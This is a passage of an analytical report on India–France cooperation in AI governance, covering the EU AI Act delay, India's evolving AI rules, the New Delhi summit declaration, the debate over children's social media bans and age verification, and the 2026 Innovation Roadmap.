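| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
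| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| New ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The EU said the delay was needed because the technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready, and neither were many of the national authorities. The law firm Steptoe stresses that duties already in force, including those for general-purpose models, still apply.

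Some changes to the content are also important for India and France:

- The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, gains sole power over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.
- A part of a product no longer counts as a safety component if its only purpose is convenience or better performance.
- Small companies can use a simpler quality management system, an option that only the very smallest had before.
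- The Commission can remove duties from the AI Act where product safety law already gives equal protection.

### India's guidelines and existing laws

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its AI Governance Guidelines, which are not legally binding, on 5 November 2025. They set out seven principles and group their recommendations into six areas, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). One principle, "innovation over restraint", means that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before caution. The guidelines propose a governance group of senior officials, a database of AI incidents and a technical role for the new IndiaAI Safety Institute.

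In December 2025 the Indian government told the upper house of parliament that the country did not need a single AI law at that stage. It said existing laws and industry regulators could deal with most risks. India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026) covers the two most important laws, the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023.

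India's approach works best where a strong regulator already exists. If a bank's AI system refuses loans unfairly, the Reserve Bank of India can act against the bank. But an employer that screens job applicants with AI has no comparable regulator. In the EU, both systems would be high-risk.

India has one set of binding rules specifically for AI. In February 2026 the government amended its IT Rules to require labels on deepfakes (Pattanaik, 2026, *From Guidelines to Law*). The change took effect on 20 February, the day after Modi called for such labels at the summit. French and Indian rules are closest on this point, because the EU's rules on marking AI-generated content have much the same purpose. A developer could probably build one labelling system for both markets.

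#### New guidelines from Indian regulators

Other Indian authorities have started writing their own AI guidelines. On 30 October 2026, the telecoms regulator published a draft on the responsible use of AI in telecoms networks, discussed in *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026). A few days later, Cert-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued security audit guidelines that sort AI systems into four risk tiers.

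On paper, Cert-In is stricter than the EU in one respect, because it makes no exceptions for start-ups with high-risk or critical systems, while the EU has just extended its concessions for small companies. But Cert-In's document does not give its legal basis, its starting date or the consequences of ignoring it, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). A start-up could not tell from the document whether it had to comply.

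Both systems have risk tiers, but the EU bases its tiers on possible harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, while Cert-In uses its tiers to plan security audits. For example, a recruitment tool could be very secure and still reject qualified women.

#### The turn towards a law

The Indian government changed its mind about an AI law during 2026. In July S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top official, said existing laws had dealt with the first problems AI raised but that India might now need separate legislation (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month.

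Vaishnaw wanted the paper to focus on safety and named deepfakes as a particular danger. He also said legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October he said the risks now justified a law.

By 6 December the paper had still not appeared. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models, and linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. That could be a good reason to rewrite a paper about safety, but the ministry had already missed its own deadline a month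 earlier.

Vaishnaw also suggested that the countries with the world's three or four leading AI ecosystems should agree on shared principles for evaluating AI. His proposal does not fit well with Macron's idea that France and India would write the rules together, because India is third in a well-known Stanford University ranking but France is not in the top four.

### One diagnostic tool in two countries

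Suppose a company in Bengaluru develops software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays and wants to sell it to hospitals in India and France.

| | France | India |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software a medical device? | Yes, under EU law | Yes. India has regulated such software since 2020. |
| Who checks it before sale? | Normally an independent body that an EU country has approved | A government licensing authority |
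| Which AI rules apply? | The high-risk rules of the AI Act, from August 2028 | No binding ones. The Indian Council of Medical Research published ethical guidelines in 2023. |
| Must the doctor tell the patient about the AI? | Yes, under a French law of 2021 | No binding rule specific to AI |
| How does the law protect patient data? | The GDPR gives health data extra protection. | The 2023 Act treats health data like other personal data. |

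Both countries therefore regulate the tool under medical device law, which sorts devices into risk classes. The company could use much of the same evidence in both, including its clinical studies and quality control records. Until August 2028, the two countries' rules for this tool are more similar than they are reputed to be.

The AI Act will then add requirements that India lacks. The most important for this tool is probably that its data must reflect the people and places where the company intends hospitals to use it. The company would have to show that its data also suits patients in Lyon, whose disease may be less advanced than that of patients in Bengaluru. Indian AI rules would not require this of a French company selling in India, though the licensing authority could ask for clinical evidence.

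Two details of the 2026 amendment could change this. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which AI Act duties are already covered by medical device law, so the list of additional requirements may shrink. The amendment also lets a company keep selling a model it first put on the EU market before August 2028, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This avoids recalling tools that work, but gives the company a reason to put off improvements. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if nothing has changed.

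### The New Delhi summit declaration

Far more countries signed the New Delhi summit's declaration than the Paris summit's. Free Malaysia Today (2026) reported that the Indian government delayed the release by a day, to 21 February 2026, to collect more signatures. At first, 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, according to GDN Online. The version on the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' website (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

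France and India signed, as did China, Russia and Iran. So did the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in Paris. The text was easy to sign because it uses the word "voluntary" ten times and mostly "takes note" of initiatives, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without promising to support it.

The declaration says most about access. Its signatories want AI resources to become more affordable, so that every country can develop and use the technology. They take note of a charter on spreading AI more widely and of a "Global AI Impact Commons", where countries can find and copy successful uses of AI. Neither provides money or computing capacity.

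The passage on safety is much weaker. It calls secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust", recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and mentions a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary collection of tools, tests and good practice. The words "safety", "risk" and "rights" do not appear in the declaration. France and India had included human rights in their own Declaration of February 2025, so gaining more signatories meant accepting a text that promised less than their earlier one.

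AI companies also made two promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, to study how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes these commitments as voluntary. Better tests in Indian languages would be useful. But at the Seoul summit in 2024, companies had promised to say which risks would be too severe for them to release a model, and the New Delhi summit produced no comparable commitment.

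### The American position and Macron's reply

The American delegation warned against centralised global control of AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. Its leader, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI altogether. The United States had also declined to support the International AI Safety Report, an international expert panel's review of the evidence, published shortly before the summit. It could still sign the declaration without contradicting itself, because the text creates no rules or institutions that could bind it.

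Macron said in his speech that, "opposite to what some misinformed friends have been saying", Europe was "not blindly focused on regulation". He named nobody, but he probably meant American officials. B360's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to 'shape rules' with allies* (2026) sets his remarks beside JD Vance's warning in Paris a year earlier that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative sector". Macron argued that "safe spaces" such as Europe "win in the long run".

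Macron's reply was less convincing because France had shared some of the American concerns. In November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the general-purpose models that Mistral and others were developing. The following month, Macron warned that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer invented. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive was among dozens of European business leaders who asked the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years. A year later, the EU delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months and admitted that the burden on companies had been "heavier than expected".

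Macron was right that Europe does not regulate blindly, since it changed a law that was not working as planned. His prediction that safe spaces win in the long run cannot be tested yet, because the high-risk rules have not applied for long enough, or at all.

India's position is between the American and European ones. Its principle of "innovation over restraint" is closer to the American view than to the AI Act, but its minister now wants a law. The American government's actions also don't always match its speeches. Four months after the summit, it stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, a far more drastic intervention than anything the EU has done under the AI Act.

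### What the Roadmap asks of regulators

In June 2026, the two governments agreed in the Prime Minister's Office's *India-France Innovation Roadmap 2030* to encourage cooperation between regulators, standards bodies and technical experts. The aim was to advance "interoperable, risk-based approaches to AI governance, including for frontier and generative models". Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time.

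The clause requires very little of regulators, who do not have to change a rule, share information or accept each other's tests. The Roadmap sets no date for any of this. The two governments added that innovation and national development must not be "stifled", a condition either could use to reject a rule it disliked.

"Interoperable" could mean several things, each more demanding than the last:

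1. **Shared terms.** India could use the EU's definition of a high-risk system in its future law. Companies would then have to classify each product only once.
2. **Shared tests.** France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, could test models together with the IndiaAI Safety Institute, for instance to see whether safeguards that work in French and English also work in Hindi.
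3. **Mutual recognition.** An Indian laboratory could certify the X-ray tool for sale in France, and a French one could do the same for India.

France can work with India on shared terms and tests, but it cannot offer mutual recognition. Under the AI Act, a laboratory outside the EU can certify high-risk systems only if its country has an agreement with the EU as a whole.

France has even less freedom with frontier models, although the Roadmap mentions them. The Commission has sole power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the July 2026 amendment extended that power to many systems built on them. French experts can advise the Commission and share what they learn with Indian colleagues. But if India wants the safety information that American companies must give European regulators, it will have to ask the Commission, and the companies' trade secrets would limit what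 it could get.

The clause could be most useful while India is still writing its law. Indian officials could learn from the EU's mistakes, especially its decision to set deadlines before the technical standards existed. The Joint AI Working Group, which the two leaders agreed to create the same month, would be a natural place to share these lessons.

### Too little regulation, or too much?

Most critics of the summit's results have targeted the declaration rather than the India–France partnership. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took the American signature as a sign that the industry approved of it. Fortune (2026) described the summit as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Kapoor wrote for Deutsche Welle that a series of meetings about safe AI had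 become a trade fair where safety was only one topic.

The same criticism applies to the partnership's work on severe risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or attack power grids. The Roadmap promises "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and mentions frontier models, which is more than the New Delhi declaration does. But France and India have not agreed to test any model together, warn each other of dangerous incidents or set a limit that developers must not cross.

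Defenders of the partnership could reply that it is the wrong place for such rules. The companies that make the most dangerous models are American and Chinese, and the EU already regulates those that operate in Europe. This is a fair answer for France but less so for India, which has a very large number of users and no law that requires developers to report serious AI incidents or test for dangerous abilities. An arrangement to share warnings would cost little and not need a treaty.

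#### Who protects people from the state?

On civil liberties, Pattanaik argues that India's rules bind companies far more than they bind the government. He begins with a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a computer system wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner with a similar name. The state of Telangana used the system, called Samagra Vedika, to check who was entitled to welfare. Thousands of families were removed from the welfare rolls and then had to prove that they were poor. No law required an official to explain or review the decisions.

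In France, the AI Act will treat such a system as high-risk from December 2027. The public body will have to assess the system's effects on people's rights before using it, and someone who loses a benefit will be able to ask for an explanation. Pattanaik wants India to borrow the EU's risk-based design and to hold the state to the same standard as business. That would be the place to start in making the Roadmap's promise of AI "aligned with democratic values and human rights" meaningful to people like the widow in Hyderabad.

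France has problems too. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked its highest administrative court to stop the family benefits agency from using an algorithm that scores recipients by how likely they are to have been overpaid. They argued that it singled out poor people for checks. The rules in both countries also allow broad exemptions for security services. The AI Act does not cover national security, and India's data protection law lets the government exempt its own agencies.

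#### The case against more regulation

Opponents of regulation believe the rules can do more harm than the AI they govern. They fear that lawyers' fees and paperwork will hurt start-ups more than large companies, rules will be out of date by the time they apply, and countries will lose technology they could have built. The European delay gives these fears some support. A further argument for India is that a poor farmer or patient may have no human expert to turn to, so keeping an imperfect AI tool off the market also does harm.

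These arguments are strongest against broad rules for ordinary uses of AI and weaker against rules for general-purpose models, where the heaviest duties fall on a few companies that can afford them. They also do not explain why the Indian government, which had argued for restraint until the end of 2025, decided within a year that existing law was not enough.

In March 2024 India's IT ministry told companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" AI models. It did not clearly define "unreliable", and start-ups protested that the requirement would stop them from launching products. The ministry dropped it about two weeks later. Opponents of regulation can cite this as a warning, but Pattanaik objects to the way India makes such rules, because a single ministry can issue them without a vote in Parliament and withdraw them just as easily. A law would take longer to pass, but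 developers could plan around it and citizens could rely on it in court.

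## What has followed from the promise to protect children online?

By early December 2026, neither France nor India had a ban in force on social networks for children. Macron had told the New Delhi summit that France was preparing one for under-15s and that India would "join this club". The French parliament passed the ban in July, but the Constitutional Council, which checks laws against the constitution, struck it down before it took effect. The Indian government considered several age limits and now seems to prefer that platforms regulate themselves.

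### What India had said, and what it has done since

India had said only that it was discussing age-based restrictions with social media companies, according to Outlook Business' *French President Macron Calls On PM Modi to Ban Social Media*. Macron nevertheless spoke as if India had already decided, and ThePrint quotes him as calling it "great news that India will join such an approach". SuperKalam's *French President Macron urged India to 'join the club'* attributes India's statement to the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, and adds that the states of Andhra Pradesh and Goa were considering their own limits. Companies could challenge a state ban in court, because India's constitution gives the national parliament power over communications.

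Indian officials have sent mixed signals since then:

- **July 2026:** Modi told the Australian prime minister that Australia's ban for under-16s was "inspiring the world". S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said India was still consulting on restrictions and had made no final decision, according to Prokerala's *Centre in talks with stakeholders on social media curbs for kids* (2026).
- **August:** A consultation by the IT ministry concluded that a blanket ban would not be effective. The national child rights commission was writing a code of conduct for platforms instead, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY consultation says blanket social media ban for children won’t be effective* (2026) reported.
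- **September:** The Supreme Court asked for stronger safeguards. The government then considered stopping under-18s from opening accounts independently, according to Sakshi Post's *India May Restrict Social Media Access for Under-18s* (2026).
- **October:** The government said it had no current plan to ban social media for under-18s, Tamil Murasu's *சிறார்களுக்கு சமூக ஊடகத் தடை இல்லை* (2026) reported.
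- **November:** The government was leaning towards self-regulation and away from an age limit, according to the Malayalam-language news site Sirajlive.

The September and October reports are compatible, because a rule that teenagers need a parent's permission is not a ban. India has already passed a law that comes close to such a rule, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. From May 2027, it will require companies, with some exceptions, to get a parent's verifiable consent before they process the data of anyone under 18. It will also restrict tracking children and targeting advertising at them. A social network can't run an account without processing data, so a 17-year-old will need a parent's permission to join one in India but not in France.

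### How the French ban failed

Laure Miller, a member of the French parliament, introduced the bill in November 2025. The National Assembly passed it at first reading on 26 January 2026, about three weeks before Macron's speech.

Parliament had been warned that the ban might be unconstitutional. In January, the Conseil d'État, which advises on bills, raised concerns about children's rights and parents' authority. A committee of the Sénat cited both concerns when it objected to a flat ban. The two chambers still adopted a flat ban on 21 July, to start on 1 September. Within three days, two groups of left-wing deputies had referred the law to the Constitutional Council.

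The Council accepted that protecting children from addiction, isolation, harassment and pornography can justify limits on their access to social networks. But it held that access to online services is part of freedom of expression, so any limit must be suitable, necessary and proportionate. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026) finds three faults with the ban:

- **It covered too many services.** The law exempted online encyclopaedias, educational and scientific directories, and some open-source software platforms. It could still have kept children out of hobby forums, multiplayer games and networks linked to school activities, even if nobody had shown that these were dangerous.
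- **It ignored the child's situation.** Parents could not lift the ban or allow a particular service, however mature their child was.
- **It lacked privacy safeguards.** A ban for under-15s means that everyone else, including adults, has to prove their age. The law set no conditions or limits for how they would do so.

The Council did not examine the rest of the law, which also extends the ban on mobile phones in schools to upper secondary schools.

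EU law had made the privacy problem harder to solve. The European Commission said in July that the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, currently prevents a single country from requiring a platform such as TikTok to check ages. Meineck (2026), in *EU-Kommission bremst Macron*, points out that this could leave national bans with no practical effect. France therefore had to regulate age checks closely enough to satisfy its constitution without giving platforms orders that only the EU could give.

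### The second French attempt and the EU's own plan

Macron asked the government for a legally stronger text and wanted parliament to adopt it by spring 2027, according to Telecompaper's *French court blocks social media ban for under-15s*. He also wrote to European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to ask for an EU-wide social media ban for under-15s.

France sent a new draft to the Commission on 14 September. It restricts addictive features and no longer bans whole platforms, according to Journal de l'Economie's *Réseaux sociaux* (2026). Teenagers aged 13 and over could use social networks with their parents' consent, according to Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux*. These changes respond to the Council's first two objections.

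Three days later, the Commission presented its own proposal, the KIDS Act. It would bar children under 13 from social networks. From 13 to 15, children could have a "mini account" linked to a parent's account, with a limit of one hour a day. After that, they could open their own accounts on services considered safe.

| Rule | Age limit | Can parents allow access? | Status in early December 2026 |
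|---|---|---|---|
| French law of July 2026 | 15 | No | The Constitutional Council struck down the ban on 14 August. |
| New French draft | 15 | Yes, from 13 | France has sent it to the Commission for review. |
| EU KIDS Act | 13, with limits until 15 | Yes, from 13 | The Commission has proposed it. |
| Indian data protection law | 18 | Yes | The rules on children apply from May 2027. |
| Australian law | 16 | No | In force since 10 December 2025 |

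The KIDS Act could delay the French law. Countries normally have to wait three months after notifying the Commission of such a draft before they can adopt it, so France would have to wait until mid-December. But on 29 October, a Commission spokesman said that national bills overlapping with the KIDS Act would have to wait twelve months. In July, von der Leyen had left room for countries to set higher ages, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*.

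Reports disagree about whether this freeze applies to France. Le Fil IA's *KIDS Act* (2026), an AI-written news summary, describes France as exempt because its waiting period ended before the KIDS Act appeared. That can only be true of the July law, whose ban no longer exists. Loupia's *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux mineurs* (2026) more convincingly warns that nothing guarantees an exemption for the new law. A twelve-month wait would last until September 2027, four months after Macron's presidency ends.

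### What the Roadmap asks for

In the Innovation Roadmap of June 2026, France and India made child safety online a priority of their AI partnership. They did not mention a ban or any minimum age. PMINDIA's text has them building on India's "emerging techno-legal framework" and on the Expert Engagement Group on AI and Child Safety, which met at the New Delhi summit. They promise "concrete synergies" in three areas:

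- **Privacy-preserving age assurance** means finding out whether someone is old enough while learning as little else as possible. "Assurance" is a broader term than "verification", because it also covers estimates, for instance from a photo of the person's face.
- **Safety by design** means building protection into a product before children use it. A social network could make teenagers' accounts private by default, and a chatbot could refuse sexual role play with anyone who might be a child.
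- **Outcome-based standards** judge a product by what happens to its users. A procedural standard might ask whether a company has a policy on self-harm. An outcome-based one could require testers to hold 1,000 conversations in which a "child" mentions self-harm, and set a maximum number of dangerous answers.

The third area is the most ambitious. It would suit the partnership well because French and Indian testers could run the same conversations in French, Hindi and Tamil. But the governments limit these standards to AI systems that "materially interact with children" without defining the phrase. It clearly covers a talking toy, but it is less clear whether it covers a general chatbot for adults that many teenagers also use.

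The clause sets no deadline and names no agency to do the work. It would be useful to India even without a ban, because asking for parents' consent also requires companies to know who is under 18.

### How to prove an age without giving a name

The Commission presented a prototype of an age-verification app in July 2025. The app shares its technical specifications with the digital identity wallets that EU countries are due to introduce by the end of 2026, according to the Bulgarian communications regulator, CRC. Suppose Léa, who is 16, wants to open an account on a social network that requires users to be at least 15. A system of this kind could work as follows:

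1. Léa proves her age once to an issuer, such as a public agency, for instance with the chip in her identity card.
2. The issuer puts a batch of digital certificates on her phone. Each one states that the holder is at least 15 and carries the issuer's digital signature. None contains her name or date of birth.
3. When she signs up, the social network asks her phone for proof of age.
4. Léa approves the request, and the phone sends one certificate.
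5. The network checks the signature with the issuer's public key. It does not need to contact the issuer, which therefore doesn't learn which site she is joining.
6. The phone never uses that certificate again, so two sites cannot compare certificates to find out that they have the same user.

The network can confirm that Léa is old enough without the issuer learning what she does online. France already requires pornography sites to offer at least one "double anonymity" method that works this way.

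If the issuer kept a copy of every certificate and shared the copies with the network, the two could identify Léa. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent this by letting her phone show mathematically that it holds a valid certificate without revealing which one. Even then, the network would see her internet address and whatever she posted about herself.

A 13-year-old can also pass the system's age check by borrowing an older brother's phone, or avoid it by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in a country without an age limit. Some teenagers over 15 have no suitable identity document and would need another way to prove their age. Estimating age from a face requires no documents, but errors of a year or two are common, so it is a poor way to tell a 14-year-old from a 15-year-old.

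Parental consent makes privacy harder to protect. A certificate can prove that Léa is over 15 without linking her to anyone, but if her younger brother needs his mother's permission, the system has to establish that she is his mother. The French Constitutional Council wanted both a role for parents and better privacy, and the new French law will have to balance the two. In India, parents will be able to prove their identity and age with a digital token from a government-backed service, but that doesn't prove they are the child's parents.

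### Do age limits work?

Australia has the most experience with a national ban. Since 10 December 2025, ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Companies risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, while children and parents face no penalty. Platforms cannot make a government identity document the only way to prove age.

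In January 2026, the Australian government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is nearly two for every Australian aged 8 to 15, so many children must have had several. Companies acted on a large scale, but the figure does not measure how many children left social media, since some will have opened new accounts with a false age or moved to services outside the ban. It also does not measure whether children sleep better or feel less anxious.

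The best experiments on well-being involve adults. Before the 2020 American election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some users of Facebook and Instagram to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and others for one. About 35,000 people took part. Those who stayed away for six weeks reported better moods than those who stayed away for one, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. These effects are small, since an improvement of 0.06 would move an average person past about 2 per cent of the population.

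A ban for a whole age group could do more than these experiments suggest, because a child who quits alone also loses contact with friends. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with over 1,000 American university students. On average, the students wanted $59 to give up TikTok alone for four weeks, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to give it up. This is a good argument for acting collectively, though university students are older than the children these laws are meant to protect.

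### Privacy, free expression and evasion

The privacy objection is strong against a law like the first French one, which did not specify how to check users' ages. Double anonymity addresses much of the objection, but users have to trust that the issuer deletes its records, and few can verify this themselves.

Critics who object on free expression grounds argue that teenagers use social networks to follow the news, organise and find support they may not get at home. Parental consent only partly answers this, because a gay 14-year-old with hostile parents needs an online support group more than most children do and is less likely to get permission to join one. It would be better to restrict harmful features, such as endless feeds, and leave forums and support groups alone. The new French draft moves in this direction.

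Of the objections to age limits, evasion is the easiest for supporters to answer. Some teenagers also get hold of alcohol, but few people conclude that shops should sell it to everyone. An age limit can work if it changes what most children do and gives parents a rule to point to. But children who evade it by claiming to be adults may lose the protections that platforms give teenagers' accounts.

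In India, some families share one phone, so a check on the device reveals little about who is using it. Parents who use the internet less than their children may approve every request or refuse them all. Girls could lose the most in families that already restrict their use of phones. These are problems for stronger parental control, which *The Social Media Dilemma* (Dwivedi, 2026) presents as India's alternative to a government ban.

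### Chatbots need separate rules

The French ban would not have kept children away from most AI chatbots. It applied to platforms where users can connect with each other, share content and discover other people, whereas ChatGPT users usually talk only to the chatbot. A 14-year-old barred from Instagram could therefore still have talked to an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner.

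Social networks and chatbots also pose different risks. On a social network, other people may bully or groom a child, and an algorithm chooses what the child sees. A chatbot can give dangerous advice, encourage a child to rely on it or produce sexual content. Verifying age helps with both, but limiting endless feeds doesn't prevent a chatbot from agreeing with a child's plan to stop eating.

In October 2025, a European Parliament committee voted 32 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a minimum age of 16 to use social media and AI companions without parental consent, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* (2025). The vote did not create a law. The EU AI Act already bans AI systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause serious harm, but it sets no minimum age for chatbots.

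India's data protection law covers more companies than the French ban because it applies to any company that processes a child's data. From May 2027, a chatbot company will generally need a parent's consent for users under 18, just as a social network will. Once a parent has agreed, the law does not regulate what the chatbot may tell the child. Bloomberg Government quotes Macron's G7 priority as protection against "AI and digital-related abuse", which also covers chatbots. The Roadmap's outcome-based standards could address what chatbots tell children, if the two governments write those standards.

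## What did the June 2026 roadmap and later meetings add?

Modi and Macron met in Nice on 14 June 2026 and adopted the Innovation Roadmap 2030, which makes "trusted AI" a central pillar of their countries' cooperation on innovation. They also agreed to create a Joint AI Working Group. Over the next six months, officials from both countries met to discuss minerals, finance, space and supply chains, but there is no public sign that the AI group has met.

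### The meeting in Nice

The leaders held their talks at the Villa Kerylos. It was their first meeting since they raised the relationship to a Special Global Strategic Partnership in February, according to PMIndia (2026). But Modi posted on social media that day that they had "decided to elevate our ties" to this rank, as if the decision were new.

The Indian government listed 13 outcomes, two of which have "AI" in their titles, compared with one of 21 in February. These two are the working group and an Indian-sponsored university chair in "AI, Innovation and Culture" at Paris-Saclay. Several others continue earlier projects, such as the digital sciences centre and the expansion of UPI in France, where it had handled only about 9,000 payments by June.

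PMINDIA lists among the outcomes a General Security Agreement on exchanging and protecting classified information. This outcome does not mention AI but could matter for it. Such agreements set rules for handling another country's secrets, and officials need them before they can share much. France and India could, for example, use this one to exchange intelligence on cyberattacks that rely on AI.

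The Week reported that the leaders also want to double trade to about $32 billion within five years. India's Ministry of External Affairs puts trade at €13.6 billion in 2025–26, more than twice as much as a decade earlier. Doubling it again in five years would require growth of about 15 per cent a year.

Macron spoke about AI the same day, when he and Modi opened the start-up conference Bharat Innovates. The news site Paris Guardian quotes him saying all the joint projects belong to a "third wave for AI" based on open cooperation. He probably said "third way", meaning an alternative to the American and Chinese approaches.

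### What the Roadmap contains

The Roadmap has four parts and an annex:

1. **Trusted AI:** AI governance, child safety online, and ways to share data without exposing people's private information.
2. **Academic mobility:** student exchanges and the recognition of each other's qualifications.
3. **Technological sovereignty:** joint research, start-ups, aeronautics training and space.
4. **Health:** sharing data with patients' consent, building on the pilot between India's medical research council and France's Health Data Hub.

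The annex lists 19 agreements between universities, companies and other institutions.

The Roadmap says much more about AI than PMIndia's *India-France Joint Statement* (2026) from February, which gave the subject one paragraph. Compared with PMIndia's *List of Outcomes* from the February visit, some of the other measures agreed in Nice are new and others are further steps in existing projects.

| Subject | February 2026 | June 2026 |
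|---|---|---|
| AI governance | General support for "secure and trustworthy AI" | Cooperation between regulators, and a working group |
| Child safety online | Not mentioned | A priority of the AI partnership |
| India–France Innovation Network | Launched | A steering committee is "possible" |
| Digital sciences centre | Declaration of intent | "Establishment" listed as an outcome, but absent from the Roadmap |
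| Aeronautics training centre | Letter of intent | Memorandum of understanding |
| Economic security | A topic for the foreign ministers' annual dialogue | A dialogue of its own |
| Start-up exchanges | Letter of intent between T-Hub and Nord France Invest | Ten more places at Station F, and a proposed "InnoXchange Bridge" |

The Roadmap's most striking omission is computing. The Declaration of February 2025 had covered compute and open language models. The Roadmap devotes a part to technological sovereignty but contains no plan for compute, chips or language models. It doesn't mention open models either, although Macron praised them in Nice on the day he adopted the Roadmap.

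The governments may have left these subjects to companies, which own most of the models and data centres. They may also have wanted to avoid promising public money. Either way, the Roadmap does little to address the dependence Macron had complained about in New Delhi.

#### How firm are the commitments?

The Roadmap does not contain the word "shall", which treaties usually use to express duties. In eight sentences, the two countries promise that they "will" do something. Two of these promises are only to "encourage" cooperation, one between AI regulators and the other between the bodies that handle data. It would be very hard to show that a government had broken such a promise, since even a speech or seminar could count as encouragement.

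The wording on start-ups and research is often even weaker. The InnoXchange Bridge "could provide" access to laboratories and investors in both countries. The governments "intend to explore" more contact between small companies and "express interest in continuing discussions" about their joint campus for health sciences.

The firmest promise is to establish the aeronautics training campus in Kanpur, and the most precise is to hold two space events in the same week of September, one in Bengaluru and one in Paris. Modi addressed the Paris summit by video on 10 September, according to IANS's *India and France deepen cooperation in space, critical technologies and economic security* (2026).

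The AI passages have no dates, budget or responsible agency. A firmer text might have included a commitment that anyone could check, such as requiring the two countries' AI safety institutes to test a model together by the end of 2027 and publish the results.

The Roadmap repeats one numerical target, France's goal of hosting 30,000 Indian students by 2030. About 10,000 study there now, and India's Ministry of External Affairs says most of those who arrive each year study business management. France could therefore reach its target without attracting many future AI researchers.

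### The Joint AI Working Group

The Indian government has described the group's task in three ways. According to PMIndia's account of the talks, the leaders created it to expand cooperation on AI. The list of outcomes describes it as "focused on AI governance", and the foreign ministry's July 2026 brief refers to AI "and its global governance".

These tasks call for different people. A group meant to expand cooperation could plan joint research or shared access to compute, and would need officials who control budgets. A group on governance would need regulators and diplomats to compare the two countries' rules and prepare common positions for international meetings. The PMINDIA text of the Roadmap does not mention the group, so it is unclear whether its members are supposed to carry out the AI clauses.

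Neither government seems to have named the group's members or chairs. India's IT ministry and France's ambassador for digital affairs would be obvious choices to lead it because they led the Paris summit's governance group.

A delay of nearly six months is not unusual for a body of this kind. France and India signed a declaration of intent on health in January 2024, and their working group on health first met a year later. The leaders also agreed on the Economic Security Dialogue in Nice, and it first met five months later.

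Officials can move faster, though. France and India signed a declaration of intent on critical minerals in February 2026, and ANI's *India-France Critical Minerals JWG* (2026) reports that the working group on that subject met in New Delhi on 6–7 July. The French co-chair was Benjamin Gallezot, whose job is to secure France's supply of strategic minerals. The AI group has no publicly known official whose main task is to get results on AI.

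The delay has a cost, because the Indian government could settle the main definitions in its planned AI law before the group starts work.

### How many of the 19 agreements concern AI?

Going by their titles, only one of the 19 agreements has AI as a subject. Another involves a company with "AI" in its name.

| Type of agreement | Number | Example | Is AI in the title? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student exchanges | 6 | IIT Madras and CentraleSupélec | No |
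| Incubators and entrepreneurship | 5 | IIT Bombay and Institut Polytechnique de Paris | No |
| General academic cooperation | 4 | Indian Institute of Science and Université Grenoble Alpes | No |
| Technology projects with companies | 4 | IIT Tirupati and Safran Electronics & Defense | In two of the four |

The agreement that covers AI is between IIT Gandhinagar and BlaBlaCar, a French car-sharing company. It is an "expression of interest" in exploring joint work on several topics, including AI, transport and sustainability, and it commits the partners to even less than a typical letter of intent.

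The other is a memorandum between CYRAN AI and Safran Aircraft Engines. The title does not specify what they will do. An engine maker could use AI to find cracks in parts or predict when an engine needs repair. France and India already work together in this industry.

Some of the general agreements may also lead to AI research. Université Grenoble Alpes and Université Côte d'Azur, which signed with IIT Bombay, both have strong AI institutes. Any such research will depend on individual professors finding partners and money.

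Four of the 19 agreements amend or renew existing ones, so Nice produced fewer than 19 new partnerships. These four are still useful, since a successful exchange programme should continue. Chand (2026), in *'Nice' meeting*, writes that the agreements expanded the canvas for collaboration "across the spectrum". This description fits academic exchange but overstates the expansion in AI.

### What start-ups gained

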